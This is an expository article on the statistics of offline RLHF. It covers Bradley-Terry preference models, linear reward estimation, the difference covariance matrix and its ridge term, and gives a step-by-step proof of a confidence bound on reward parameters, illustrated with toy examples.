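# Confidence bounds and regularisation in offline learning from human preference comparisons

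## Learning a reward and a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a numerical score, to those picks, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. In the offline version, all the picks are collected before the fitting starts. The scores will contain errors, and the engineers cannot ask the annotators for more picks to correct them.

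A statistical theory describes how large those errors can be and how much harm they can do. It starts from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) credits that paper with the first finite-sample guarantees for this kind of training, which are bounds that hold for a finite number of comparisons and not only as the number approaches infinity.

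### Prompts, responses and labels

The theory uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A prompt is a state s, a response is an action a, and a policy π is a rule that produces a response to each prompt. A language model is a policy that samples its responses from a distribution. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent. That makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a state, takes one action and earns one reward, and the action does not affect which state comes next.

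Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from several language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's response. In the theory, this comparison becomes one row of data, (s, a⁰, a¹, y), where y is 1 if the second response wins and 0 if the first does. A dataset consists of n such rows. Each label is a single bit, so it doesn't record how much better the winner was, or whether the annotator cared about the correct name or the caveat.

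Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define offline RLHF as learning only from a dataset collected beforehand, and online RLHF as learning in which further preferences can be gathered during training. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) notes that the offline setting is natural when annotators are not available to give feedback in real time. It is also harder, because the learner cannot request the comparisons its dataset lacks. Zhu and colleagues describe an online scheme that finds the pair of responses whose difference is worst covered by past comparisons and sends that pair to the annotators. An offline learner can identify the same pair by the same calculation, but cannot have it labelled.

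### From rewards to choices

To get from bits to scores, the theory needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a true reward r*(s, a), which nobody observes, and that annotators pick the response with the higher reward more often, though not always:

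P(y = 1) = exp(r*(s, a¹)) / [exp(r*(s, a⁰)) + exp(r*(s, a¹))] = σ(r*(s, a¹) − r*(s, a⁰)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the second response has reward 1 and the first has reward 0, the second wins with probability 2.718/(1 + 2.718), or about 0.73. A reward gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. With a gap of 1, the response with the lower reward still wins about 27 times in 100, so a single label is weak evidence of which response is better.

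Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right. However, the model assumes that all annotators share one reward function, and real annotators disagree for reasons other than noise.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.73, and so do rewards of 103 and 102. More generally, adding any quantity c(s) that depends only on the prompt to every response's reward leaves all label probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore reveal reward differences between responses to the same prompt, but not the absolute level of reward. The shift does not affect which response to a prompt is best, because it is the same for every response. It does matter when the score is used as a quantity in its own right. For example, Latham and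 Moharrami study policies that must keep a protected group's expected reward above some minimum, and that minimum has no meaning until the zero point of the reward is fixed.

### The linear reward and its estimate

A reward function could in principle be anything. The theory assumes that it is linear in features that the analyst already has:

r(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a).

The feature map φ turns a prompt and a response into a vector of d numbers, and θ is a vector of d weights. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues obtain φ by removing the model's last layer and using the values that fed into it. φ stays fixed, and only θ is learned from the data. Liu and colleagues list the resulting values of d for a range of models: 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

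Reward models used in practice resemble the assumed model, a linear function of fixed features, but seldom match it exactly. Lambert describes the usual design as a small linear layer on the language model's final hidden state. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced a large human-annotated dataset, built its conventional reward models this way, with a layer that converts the representation at the end of the response into one number. However, engineers commonly train the layers underneath as well, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge was done for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with RLHF. *OR Else* (2026) has the opposite mismatch. Its reward model has a frozen backbone, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but the trained part on top has a hidden layer and so is not linear. The backbone supplies 2,048 features and the training set had 8,000 pairs, or about four comparisons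 per feature. Latham and Moharrami warn that the standard confidence bound does not automatically extend to networks whose layers all train together, and that fitting a linear layer to frozen features does not show that the true reward is linear in them.

The assumption also requires every feature vector to have length at most L and the true parameter vector θ* to have length at most B. The reward gap between any two responses is therefore at most 2LB. With L = B = 1, the largest possible gap is 2, so no response can be preferred to another with probability above 88 per cent. Choosing B therefore means assuming a limit on how consistently annotators can prefer one response to another. If they agree on some pair 99 times in 100, the gap for that pair is about 4.6, and with L = 1, B must be at least 2.3.

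Under linearity, the probability of a label depends only on the feature difference x = φ(s, a¹) − φ(s, a⁰):

P(y = 1) = σ(θ*ᵀx).

This is ordinary logistic regression with x as the input. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, build their whole analysis on that reduction. The log-likelihood of a candidate θ, which measures how probable it makes the choices in the data, is

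ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(θᵀxᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−θᵀxᵢ) ],

and the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), written θ̂, is the θ of length at most B that makes ℓ(θ) largest. If several are tied, any of them will do.

In a toy example with two features, the first is 1 if the response is accurate and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it is funny and 0 otherwise. (The coordinates of a real φ are not interpretable in this way.) The dataset has 100 comparisons. In 96 of them the responses differ only in accuracy, and the accurate one wins 70 times. In the other 4 they differ only in humour, and the funny one wins 3 times. The likelihood splits into one part for each feature and is maximised where the predicted win rates equal the observed ones, which gives θ̂₁ = log(70/26) = 0.99 for accuracy and θ̂₂ = log(3/1) = 1.10 for humour. With B = 2, the length limit has no effect.

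The two weights are nearly equal, but θ̂₂ is based on much less evidence. If one of the 70 wins for accuracy had gone the other way, θ̂₁ would have dropped to 0.94. If one of the 3 wins for humour had gone the other way, θ̂₂ would have dropped to 0. If the funny response had won all 4 times, the likelihood would have increased with θ₂ without reaching a maximum, and only the limit B would have kept the estimate finite.

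The toy comparisons covered both features. If none had involved humour, every value of θ₂ would have fitted equally well. This would be a more serious problem than the missing zero point, because a new pair of responses may well differ in humour, and the unknown weight would then decide which one scores higher. Zhu and colleagues require the entries of θ to sum to zero, which removes one such ambiguity in the special case where each response has its own feature, but leaves the others unresolved.

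### The greedy policy and what it can lose

With θ̂ in hand, the obvious next step is to pick, for each prompt, the response with the highest estimated reward:

π̂(s) = the response a that maximises θ̂ᵀφ(s, a).

This is the greedy policy. It makes no allowance for error in θ̂. (Engineers usually get to their policy by gradual training, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model, but the theory is easier to follow without the penalty at first.) The measure of its quality is sub-optimality, the true reward it gives up on average compared with the best policy π*:

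SubOpt(π̂) = E[ r*(s, π*(s)) − r*(s, π̂(s)) ],

with the average taken over prompts. The unit is the same reward unit as in the Bradley-Terry model. If a policy loses exactly 1 on every prompt, annotators who see its responses next to the best ones will prefer the best ones 73 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues let the comparison policy be any policy at all, which is useful when the data say little about the very best one.

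In the toy case, suppose a new prompt has two candidate responses, one accurate and dull, the other funny and wrong. Their estimated rewards are 0.99 and 1.10, so the greedy policy picks the funny one. If annotators actually give accuracy a weight of 1 and are indifferent to humour, this choice loses a full unit of reward. The error comes from humour's 3 wins in 4 comparisons, but if each comparison were a fair coin flip, 3 or more wins would occur with probability 5/16.

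Choosing the candidate with the highest estimated score makes the problem worse, because the top candidate among many is disproportionately likely to have a score that is too high. Scores can be furthest off on the poorly tested features. Enough optimisation leads to reward over-optimisation, where the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Chen and colleagues describe the failure to account for reward uncertainty as a major caveat of the standard RLHF framework.

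### Measuring error direction by direction

The simplest measure of the error in θ̂ is its ordinary distance from θ*. When L = 1, the error in any one reward is at most this distance, and Zhou and colleagues show that the greedy policy's sub-optimality is at most twice the distance. But one badly tested direction is enough to make the distance large, even if no sensible policy depends on that direction. In the toy case, nearly all of the possible error is in the humour weight, which the distance alone doesn't show.

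A weighted norm keeps track of it. For a matrix M with no negative eigenvalues, the weighted length of a vector v is

‖v‖_M = √(vᵀMv).

If M is the identity matrix, this is ordinary length. The theory uses a matrix Σ, the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons, which in the toy case has 0.96 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Using Σ gives more weight to errors that are easier to detect from the data. An error of 1 in the accuracy weight has length √0.96, or 0.98, while an error of 1 in the humour weight has length √0.04, or 0.2.

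A confidence set contains every θ within some weighted distance of the estimate. With a radius of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the set extends 0.5/0.98 = 0.51 either side of the estimate along the accuracy axis, from 0.48 to 1.50. Along the humour axis it extends 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 either side, from −1.40 to 3.60, before the limit B trims the ends. The set is an ellipse about five times as long as it is wide, narrow in the direction the annotators tested 96 times and long in the direction they tested 4 times. Every accuracy weight in it is positive, but the humour weight can be positive or negative, so annotators may like or dislike jokes. Pessimism, the rule of judging each policy by the worst reward in the set, would pick the dull, accurate response here.

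The radius has to be large enough that the set contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure probability that the analyst picks, say 0.05. The probability refers to the drawing of the data. If many teams each collected a fresh dataset and built the set in the same way, at least 95 per cent of their sets would contain θ*. The same set works for all policies at once. Latham and Moharrami observe that the resulting bounds hold even for a policy chosen after looking at the data, because they all follow from the single event that θ* is in the set. Separate error bars for each response would not give that protection without a correction for the number of responses, which is enormous for a language model.

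Without the four comparisons about humour, the second diagonal entry of Σ is 0. An error in the humour weight alone then has a weighted norm of 0 whatever its size, and the ellipse becomes a band bounded in the humour direction only by the limit B. The usual repair is to add λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, to Σ. With any positive λ, errors in every direction have a positive weighted norm, and the region is an ellipse again. But the analyst chose λ, and the data still contain no comparisons about humour. This leaves open how far a policy chosen from such data can be trusted, and how λ affects the answer.

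## The covariance matrix of feature differences and its ridge term

The confidence set takes its shape from Σ, the difference covariance matrix. With xᵢ for the feature difference of the i-th comparison, the definition is

Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ) / n.

Σ is a d × d matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the average product of the j-th and k-th coordinates of the feature difference x. Strictly, a covariance would subtract the mean of x first, but here that mean depends on which response is listed first in each pair. Swapping the two responses changes x to −x but leaves xxᵀ unchanged. Σ doesn't depend on the labels, so an engineer can compute it from the pairs alone, before annotation begins.

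### Evidence in each direction

For a unit vector u, uᵀΣu is the average of (uᵀx)², the squared difference between the two responses along u. Σ has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the value of uᵀΣu in its direction. The eigenvalue is largest in the direction where the paired responses differ most and smallest where they differ least.

Multiplying an eigenvalue of Σ by n gives the effective number of comparisons along its eigenvector. In the toy dataset of 100 comparisons, the eigenvalues 0.96 and 0.04 become 96 and 4, the numbers of comparisons about accuracy and about humour. Each comparison counts as the square of the difference between its responses along the eigenvector, so 400 comparisons between responses that differ in humour by only 0.1 would also count as 4. Comparisons between near-duplicates therefore provide very little information. Σ does not reflect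 how evenly matched the responses in each comparison were, and some tighter bounds correct this by weighting every comparison by the variance of its label.

The eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of x, which is at most 4L², so more evidence in one direction usually means less in another. With L = 1 and the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, the average eigenvalue is below 0.001, and 8,000 comparisons give an average count below 8 per direction.

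Because Σ does not depend on the labels, it can guide the choice of pairs to compare. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) study this choice for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that, given enough data, the loss of the resulting policy is governed by the trace of I·Σ† divided by n, where Σ† inverts the non-zero eigenvalues of Σ and the matrix I measures how strongly the policy depends on each direction. A small eigenvalue therefore increases the loss only if the policy depends on the corresponding direction. In simulations with 200 prompts and 16 candidate responses to each, pairs chosen by this criterion led to policies whose loss was 4 to 44 per cent smaller than with Dope, a rival selection method, and 58 to 61 per cent smaller than with a one-batch version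 of ActiveDPO, another rival.

### What cancels

Any feature with the same value for both responses contributes a zero to x. Examples are the prompt's topic, length and language, and a constant feature that is always 1. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1) up to sign, so Σ has 0 and 1 on its diagonal, and the first weight does not affect the labels. Han and colleagues run simulations with 12 features, of which 4 describe the prompt, 4 describe the response and 4 are products of the two. The 4 prompt features cancel in every pair, so Σ has at most 8 non-zero eigenvalues however many comparisons the annotators make.

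Directions with eigenvalue zero make up the null space of Σ. If v is such a direction, vᵀx is zero for every comparison in the data. As Latham and Moharrami point out, adding any multiple of v to the parameter vector then leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged, so the likelihood is the same for all the resulting parameter vectors.

A null direction v is harmless if responses to the same prompt can never differ along it, as with the topic of the prompt, but not if they can, as with humour. Since φ is known, an engineer can tell the two cases apart without further labels by computing the features of candidate responses to the same prompt and checking whether any two differ along v.

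Σ can also have a null space because there are too few comparisons. Each comparison raises the rank of Σ by at most one, so a reward model with the 12,288 features of GPT-3 needs at least that many comparisons before every eigenvalue can be positive. Many analyses assume that the average of xxᵀ over all possible comparisons has no null space. Latham and Moharrami do too, but warn that this does not guarantee full rank in a finite sample, and that some eigenvalues may be very small even if the reference policy gives every response some probability.

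### One feature per response

The null space is easiest to see when each response has its own feature. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) analysed this case in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* for items such as search results or chess players. There are d items, θ is the vector of their quality scores, and comparing item j with item k gives a vector x with 1 in position j, −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere.

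Σ is then a graph Laplacian, a standard matrix for describing a network. The items are the nodes, and a link joins two items if someone compared them, with a weight w equal to the share of comparisons that the pair received. For any vector v, vᵀΣv is the sum over links of w(vⱼ − vₖ)². Suppose that 90 per cent of queries set A against B and 10 per cent set B against C. Then Σ is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
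| A | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| B | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| C | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The eigenvalues are 0, 0.146 and 1.854. The largest corresponds to a direction close to A against B. The middle one corresponds roughly to C against the average of A and B, where the evidence is about 13 times weaker. Nobody compared A with C, but the data still determine the A–C gap because it is the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps. Most of the error in the A–C estimate comes from the B–C gap.

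The zero eigenvalue belongs to the vector (1, 1, 1). Every x has one 1 and one −1, so raising all three scores by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged. Shah and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring the scores to sum to zero. They also require the graph to be connected, meaning a chain of comparisons links any two items.

Connected graphs still differ a great deal in quality. The eigenvalues of a Laplacian of this kind always add up to 2, so the second-smallest is at most 2/(d − 1). Comparing all pairs equally often reaches that limit, which is 1 for three items, while the 90/10 split gives 0.146. Shah and colleagues show that squared error in the Σ-weighted norm is of order d/n on every connected graph, while ordinary squared error depends on the graph. The weighted norm does not reflect this difference because it gives little weight to errors in directions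 that the comparisons test badly. Ordinary squared error is of order d²/n when annotators compare all pairs, and also when they compare one central item with each of the others. When they compare each item only with its neighbours in a line, the worst-case error is at least of order d³/n. In simulations, the all-pairs and central-item designs also had the smallest errors, and the largest came from the line and from two fully compared halves joined by a single link.

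### Where the sum-zero condition fails

If the B–C link is dropped, every query compares A with B, and the eigenvalues become 0, 0 and 2. Requiring the scores to sum to zero removes (1, 1, 1) from the null space but leaves (1, 1, −2), whose entries already sum to zero. Scores of (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, 1) for A, B and C both meet this requirement, and both imply that A beats B 73 per cent of the time, but C is the worst item under the first set and the best under the second. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, shows that a linear constraint of this type identifies the scores provided that the comparison graph is connected.

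Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so with a thousand prompts the comparison graph has at least a thousand disconnected pieces, and a separate constant can be added to each prompt's scores without changing the comparisons. Requiring all the scores to sum to zero removes only one of these thousand shifts. The remaining 999 don't affect which response is chosen for a prompt, but a unique parameter vector requires the scores to sum to zero within each prompt, which is the condition Han and colleagues use.

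The problem is harder for general features, because the entries of θ are now weights on features rather than scores of responses, so the all-ones vector has no special role. Zhu and colleagues still impose the sum-zero condition on every linear reward, with the stated purpose of making θ* identifiable, but the condition doesn't achieve this. One of their own proofs uses four responses with features (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The third feature is always 0, so its weight can take whatever value makes the weights sum to zero, and the condition leaves the other two weights unconstrained. If annotators compared only the first response with the second, the first feature's weight could vary with the third compensating, and the data would not determine whether the second response beats the third.

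The condition can also exclude the true parameter vector. In the accuracy and humour example, it would force the humour weight to be the negative of the accuracy weight. If annotators give accuracy a weight of 1 and are indifferent to humour, their weights would fall outside the allowed set, even though the 100 comparisons identify both weights without the condition.

The conditions needed to identify θ* depend on the span of the feature differences, which is the set of all their linear combinations. If the differences span the whole space, Σ has no null space and θ* is unique. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes this as the usual full-rank condition for a linear Bradley-Terry reward. If they do not, Han and colleagues let the parameters vary only within the span. The within-prompt sum-zero condition is the special case of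 this restriction for one feature per response.

Shared features can also help with identification. According to *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026), identification depends on the features, the constraints and the comparison graph together, and may be possible even when the graph is disconnected. Suppose A and B differ only in accuracy, C and D differ only in humour, and annotators compare A with B and C with D. No chain of comparisons connects A to C, but the two comparisons identify the weights on accuracy and humour. If those are the only features, the weights also determine the utility gap between A and C.

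### Differences compared with raw features

Cancelling what two responses share removes information along with bias. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, measure this trade-off on data with numerical rewards for several responses to each prompt. The learner can fit the scores directly (value regression) or fit the differences between scores for the same prompt (value difference regression). The true reward is a function of the features plus an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt, as when a rater marks every answer to a hard question harshly.

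For linear rewards they bound the average squared error in the predicted reward, after subtracting each prompt's average. With m prompts, k responses to each and N = mk scores in all, the bounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, are

value regression: ε + (bias terms that shrink as m grows) + τ²d/N + R²α₀²d/N²,

difference regression: τ²d′/N + R²α′²d′/N².

Here τ² is the noise variance of a score, R is the largest possible score, and d′ is the number of directions in which responses to the same prompt differ. The squared error of the best linear function is ε, which does not shrink with more data because no weights on the features can reproduce the prompt-level amounts. The constant α₀ measures how long the longest feature vector is relative to a typical one, and α′ does the same for feature differences.

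Differencing removes ε and all the bias terms, but α′ may be larger than α₀. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a single feature equals 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise. At p = 0.01 the average squared feature is 1.03, but two random responses differ only about 2 per cent of the time, so Σ is about 0.02. That makes α′ about 7, while α₀ is about 2. In another example the rare feature belongs to the prompt, so it cancels and differencing has the advantage.

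A synthetic experiment agrees with the comparison of upper bounds, which can't by itself settle which method does better in practice. The experiment used 200 prompts with 8 scored responses each, and varied how often the data contained the less common kind of response to a prompt and how large the prompt-level bias was. When the less common kind made up 2 per cent of responses and there was no bias, value regression lost 0.004 less reward than difference regression. With a bias of 0.5, difference regression lost 0.019 less, and with a bias of 2 it lost 0.249 less. When the less common kind never appeared, 5 of the 15 directions were in the null space of the differences. Value regression then lost 0.839 less reward without bias and 0.569 less at the largest bias, because it could still learn the missing weights by comparing scores across prompts.

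Lee and colleagues also trained linear scorers on frozen features from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using scores from three existing reward models. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, difference regression chose better responses with all three reward models. With 512 responses, it cut the lost reward by between 9.7 and 24.0 per cent. Human preference datasets rarely have close to 64 labelled responses per prompt, so these gains may not carry over to them.

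Someone fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons has no such choice, because the labels concern only differences. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds with logistic losses. They tried a logistic loss in one experiment, on step-by-step mathematical reasoning. A linear scorer trained on preferences led to 16 correct answers out of 100 and one trained on numerical values led to 15, a difference too small to be evidence either way.

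### Adding the ridge

The policy guarantee needs an inverse, and Σ has none if it has a null space. Adding the ridge term λI with λ > 0 makes the matrix invertible, because Σ + λI has the same eigenvectors as Σ but each eigenvalue is larger by λ, so none is zero.

The number λ has a concrete reading. The identity matrix is the sum of eⱼeⱼᵀ over the d axes, where eⱼ has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere, so

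n(Σ + λI) = x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ + nλ(e₁e₁ᵀ + … + e_d e_dᵀ).

The ridge term changes the matrix as if we had added, along each axis, nλ comparisons between responses that differ by exactly one unit. In the toy dataset, λ = 0.01 adds one such comparison about accuracy and one about humour, which raises the diagonal entries from 0.96 and 0.04 to 0.97 and 0.05. The added comparisons are imaginary and have no labels. In the example without the B–C link, the eigenvalues become λ, λ and 2 + λ, but the data still do not determine whether C is the best item or the worst. The ridge also adds the same λ along the harmless shift (1, 1, 1) as along the harmful direction (1, 1, −2).

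In high dimensions, even a small λ can add more to the sum of the eigenvalues than the data do. With L = 1, the eigenvalues of Σ sum to at most 4, while those of λI sum to λd. At d = 4,096, a λ of 0.001 contributes about 4.1, more than all the comparisons together.

Papers differ in whether they average or sum the xxᵀ terms before adding the ridge. Zhu and colleagues average, as do Latham and Moharrami, who write ν for λ. Others sum. The two conventions describe the same confidence set under the following conversion.

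| Quantity | Averaging | Summing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Σ + λI | n(Σ + λI) |
| Ridge parameter | λ | nλ |
| Weighted length of an error in θ | ℓ | √n · ℓ |
| Confidence radius | r | √n · r |
| Length of a feature vector under the inverse matrix | c | c / √n |

With 10,000 comparisons, a ridge of 1 on the summed matrix is therefore equivalent to a λ of 0.0001 on the averaged matrix. If the ridge stays at 1 as the number of comparisons n grows, the equivalent λ shrinks as 1/n.

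### Three things λ is not

Of the other quantities called regularisation in machine learning, the one most often confused with the ridge term is an L2 penalty in the estimator. An estimator with this penalty maximises the log-likelihood minus (κ/2)‖θ‖². This is equivalent to using a Gaussian prior, which assumes before seeing the data that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/κ. The penalty changes the estimate. In the toy example, setting κ = 1 lowers the accuracy weight from 0.99 to 0.94 and the humour weight from 1.10 to 0.51, so the greedy policy switches to the accurate, dull response.

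Zhu and colleagues use λ only in the norm that measures the estimate's error, and their estimator has no ridge penalty. Changing λ therefore leaves the weights at 0.99 and 1.10, and the greedy policy still picks the funny response. It changes only the confidence set, and with it the pessimistic policy. Latham and Moharrami likewise describe their ν as an auxiliary regularisation that defines the confidence norm. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, put L2 penalties in their estimators. In their synthetic experiment the penalty was about 10⁻⁸ and served only to stabilise the calculation, but in their language-model experiment they tuned it on held-out prompts. In the latter, they added the penalty to a sum of squared errors, not to an average. At 512 responses per prompt, the difference method summed over 8,192 pairs for each prompt and value regression summed over 512 scores, so the same penalty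 would have had one-sixteenth the weight per term in the difference method.

The norm bound B is an assumption about the true parameter and a hard limit on the estimate. If the funny response had won all 4 of its comparisons, a bound of B = 2 would have kept the humour weight to about 1.75 and the penalty with κ = 1 would have kept it to about 1.04, while adding λI to Σ would not have limited it.

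The Kullback-Leibler (KL) coefficient η sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from a reference policy π₀, as measured by the KL divergence. The best policy for an estimated reward r gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a | s)·exp(r(s, a)/η). If π₀ gives equal probability to the funny response and the accurate one, the funny one gets a probability of 53 per cent at η = 1 and 75 per cent at η = 0.1. Changing η does not affect the reward estimate or its confidence set.

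This last distinction is less clear in DPO, which expresses rewards through the policy. In Han and colleagues' analysis, each difference vector includes the KL coefficient β as a factor, so their covariance matrix for linear features is β²Σ. A ridge of λ on Σ corresponds to a ridge of β²λ on their matrix. With β = 0.1, a λ of 0.01 becomes 0.0001.

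## The confidence bound on the reward parameters, step by step

The radius of the confidence set comes from Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C·√(A + λB²), where A = (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n).

The curvature constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps that the assumptions allow. C is the same for every dataset, but its value is unspecified in the lemma. The statistical term A halves when the number of comparisons n doubles. The ridge contribution λB² does not depend on n, so it shrinks only if the analyst reduces λ.

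The proof is modelled on one that Shah and colleagues gave for the case of one feature per response. It treats the pairs as fixed, so Σ is also fixed and only the labels are random. Most of the steps are calculus and hold for any labels. Only the step that bounds the gradient of the loss at θ* uses probability.

### From a good fit to a small error

Let f(θ) = −ℓ(θ)/n be the average loss, Δ = θ̂ − θ* the error, and g the gradient of f at θ*. The MLE minimises f over all vectors of length at most B, and θ* is one of those vectors, so f(θ̂) ≤ f(θ*). Subtracting gᵀΔ from both sides gives

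f(θ̂) − f(θ*) − gᵀΔ ≤ −gᵀΔ.

The left side is the height of the loss at θ̂ above its tangent at θ*. A curved loss rises above its tangent, and the second derivative shows by how much:

∇²f(θ) = [σ′(θᵀx₁)x₁x₁ᵀ + … + σ′(θᵀxₙ)xₙxₙᵀ] / n.

The slope σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is 1/4 at z = 0 and falls on either side. The reward gap θᵀx lies between −2LB and 2LB, where the slope is at least

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)).

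In every direction, then, the loss curves at least γ times as much as Σ does, and Taylor's theorem gives

(γ/2)·‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −gᵀΔ.

Zhu and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, which changes only C. They make a more consequential slip in stating their lemma, where the exponents in γ contain LB instead of the 2LB used in the proof. The proof is right, because two feature vectors of length L can differ by a vector of length 2L, and their later theorem on rankings split into pairs also has 2LB. With L = B = 1, the correct γ is 0.105. The lemma's version would give 0.197 and make the statistical part of the radius about half as large as it should be.

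The right side, −gᵀΔ, mixes the gradient with the error. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality separates them. Write M for Σ + λI. Since gᵀΔ is the inner product of M^(−1/2)g and M^(1/2)Δ,

−gᵀΔ ≤ ‖g‖_{M⁻¹}·‖Δ‖_M.

The inverse norm gives more weight to gradients in directions with few comparisons, where a small change in the loss can move the estimate a long way.

### The gradient is an average of label errors

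Differentiating the loss at θ* gives

g = −(ε₁x₁ + … + εₙxₙ) / n, where εᵢ = yᵢ − σ(θ*ᵀxᵢ).

Each εᵢ is the label minus its true probability. If the second response should win 73 per cent of the time, εᵢ is 0.27 when it wins and −0.73 when it loses, so its mean is zero. Given the pairs, the errors are independent. The gradient is therefore an average of n independent zero-mean vectors, and its length shrinks like 1/√n.

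Let X be the matrix whose rows are the feature differences, and ε the vector of label errors. The squared length of the gradient is then a quadratic form, εᵀKε, with K = XM⁻¹Xᵀ/n². Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, bound such forms with explicit constants. They assume that the errors are subgaussian with parameter R, which roughly means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. For any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

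εᵀKε ≤ R²·[tr K + 2√(t·tr K²) + 2t‖K‖],

where tr is the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, and ‖K‖ is the largest eigenvalue. Zhu and colleagues take R = 1. A label error always lies in an interval of length 1, so R = ½ is also valid.

The remaining quantities follow from the eigenvalues of Σ: tr K is at most d/n, tr K² at most d/n² and ‖K‖ at most 1/n. Setting t = log(1/δ), and using 2√(dt) ≤ d + t, gives

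‖g‖²_{M⁻¹} ≤ (d + 2√(dt) + 2t) / (4n) ≤ 3(d + log(1/δ)) / (4n).

The bound of Zhu and colleagues contains the sum of the dimension d and the confidence term log(1/δ), whereas the earlier bound of Shah and colleagues contains their product. At d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sum is about 13 and the product is about 30.

### The effective dimension

The step tr K ≤ d/n can give away a great deal. If the eigenvalues of Σ are μ₁, …, μ_d, the exact value is

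n·tr K = μ₁/(μ₁ + λ) + … + μ_d/(μ_d + λ).

Statisticians call this sum the effective dimension. A direction whose eigenvalue μ is far above λ adds nearly 1 to it, a direction with μ = λ adds ½, and a null direction adds 0. In the accuracy and humour example, with eigenvalues 0.96 and 0.04 and λ = 0.01, the sum is 0.99 + 0.80 = 1.79, slightly less than d = 2.

The reduction is larger for the features of a language model. Suppose there are 4,096 features, L = 1, and each eigenvalue is half the previous one: 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. At λ = 0.001 the effective dimension is about 11.5. Real eigenvalues may fall more slowly, but they sum to at most 4L², so the effective dimension cannot exceed 4L²/λ, however many features there are.

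The rest of the proof also works with the effective dimension in place of d. Like Σ, the effective dimension does not depend on the labels, so there is little reason to use d when d is large.

### Completing the norm

Write G for the bound on ‖g‖_{M⁻¹}. So far,

(γ/2)·‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ G·‖Δ‖_M.

The two sides measure the error in different norms. Adding (γ/2)λ‖Δ‖² to both turns the left side into (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_M. On the right, all that the assumptions offer is that θ̂ and θ* both have length at most B, so they are at most 2B apart and ‖Δ‖² ≤ 4B². Hence

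(γ/2)·‖Δ‖²_M ≤ G·‖Δ‖_M + 2γλB².

This is a quadratic inequality in z = ‖Δ‖_M. Multiplied by 2/γ, it reads z² ≤ (2G/γ)z + 4λB². The product (2G/γ)z is at most 2G²/γ² + z²/2, and rearranging gives

z² ≤ 4G²/γ² + 8λB² ≤ 3A + 8λB².

That proves the lemma, with C = √8, or about 2.8.

In a null direction, the proof uses only the assumption that both vectors lie in a ball of radius B, so it takes the largest difference between them that the ball allows.

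### The same bound without a ridge

If the error is measured by Σ alone, the ridge is unnecessary. The gradient is a combination of the feature differences, so it lies in the range of Σ, the space that those differences span. The part of Δ in the null space is perpendicular to that range and contributes nothing to gᵀΔ. Cauchy-Schwarz therefore works with Σ and its pseudo-inverse Σ†:

(γ/2)·‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ ‖g‖_{Σ†}·‖Δ‖_Σ, so ‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ (2/γ)·‖g‖_{Σ†}.

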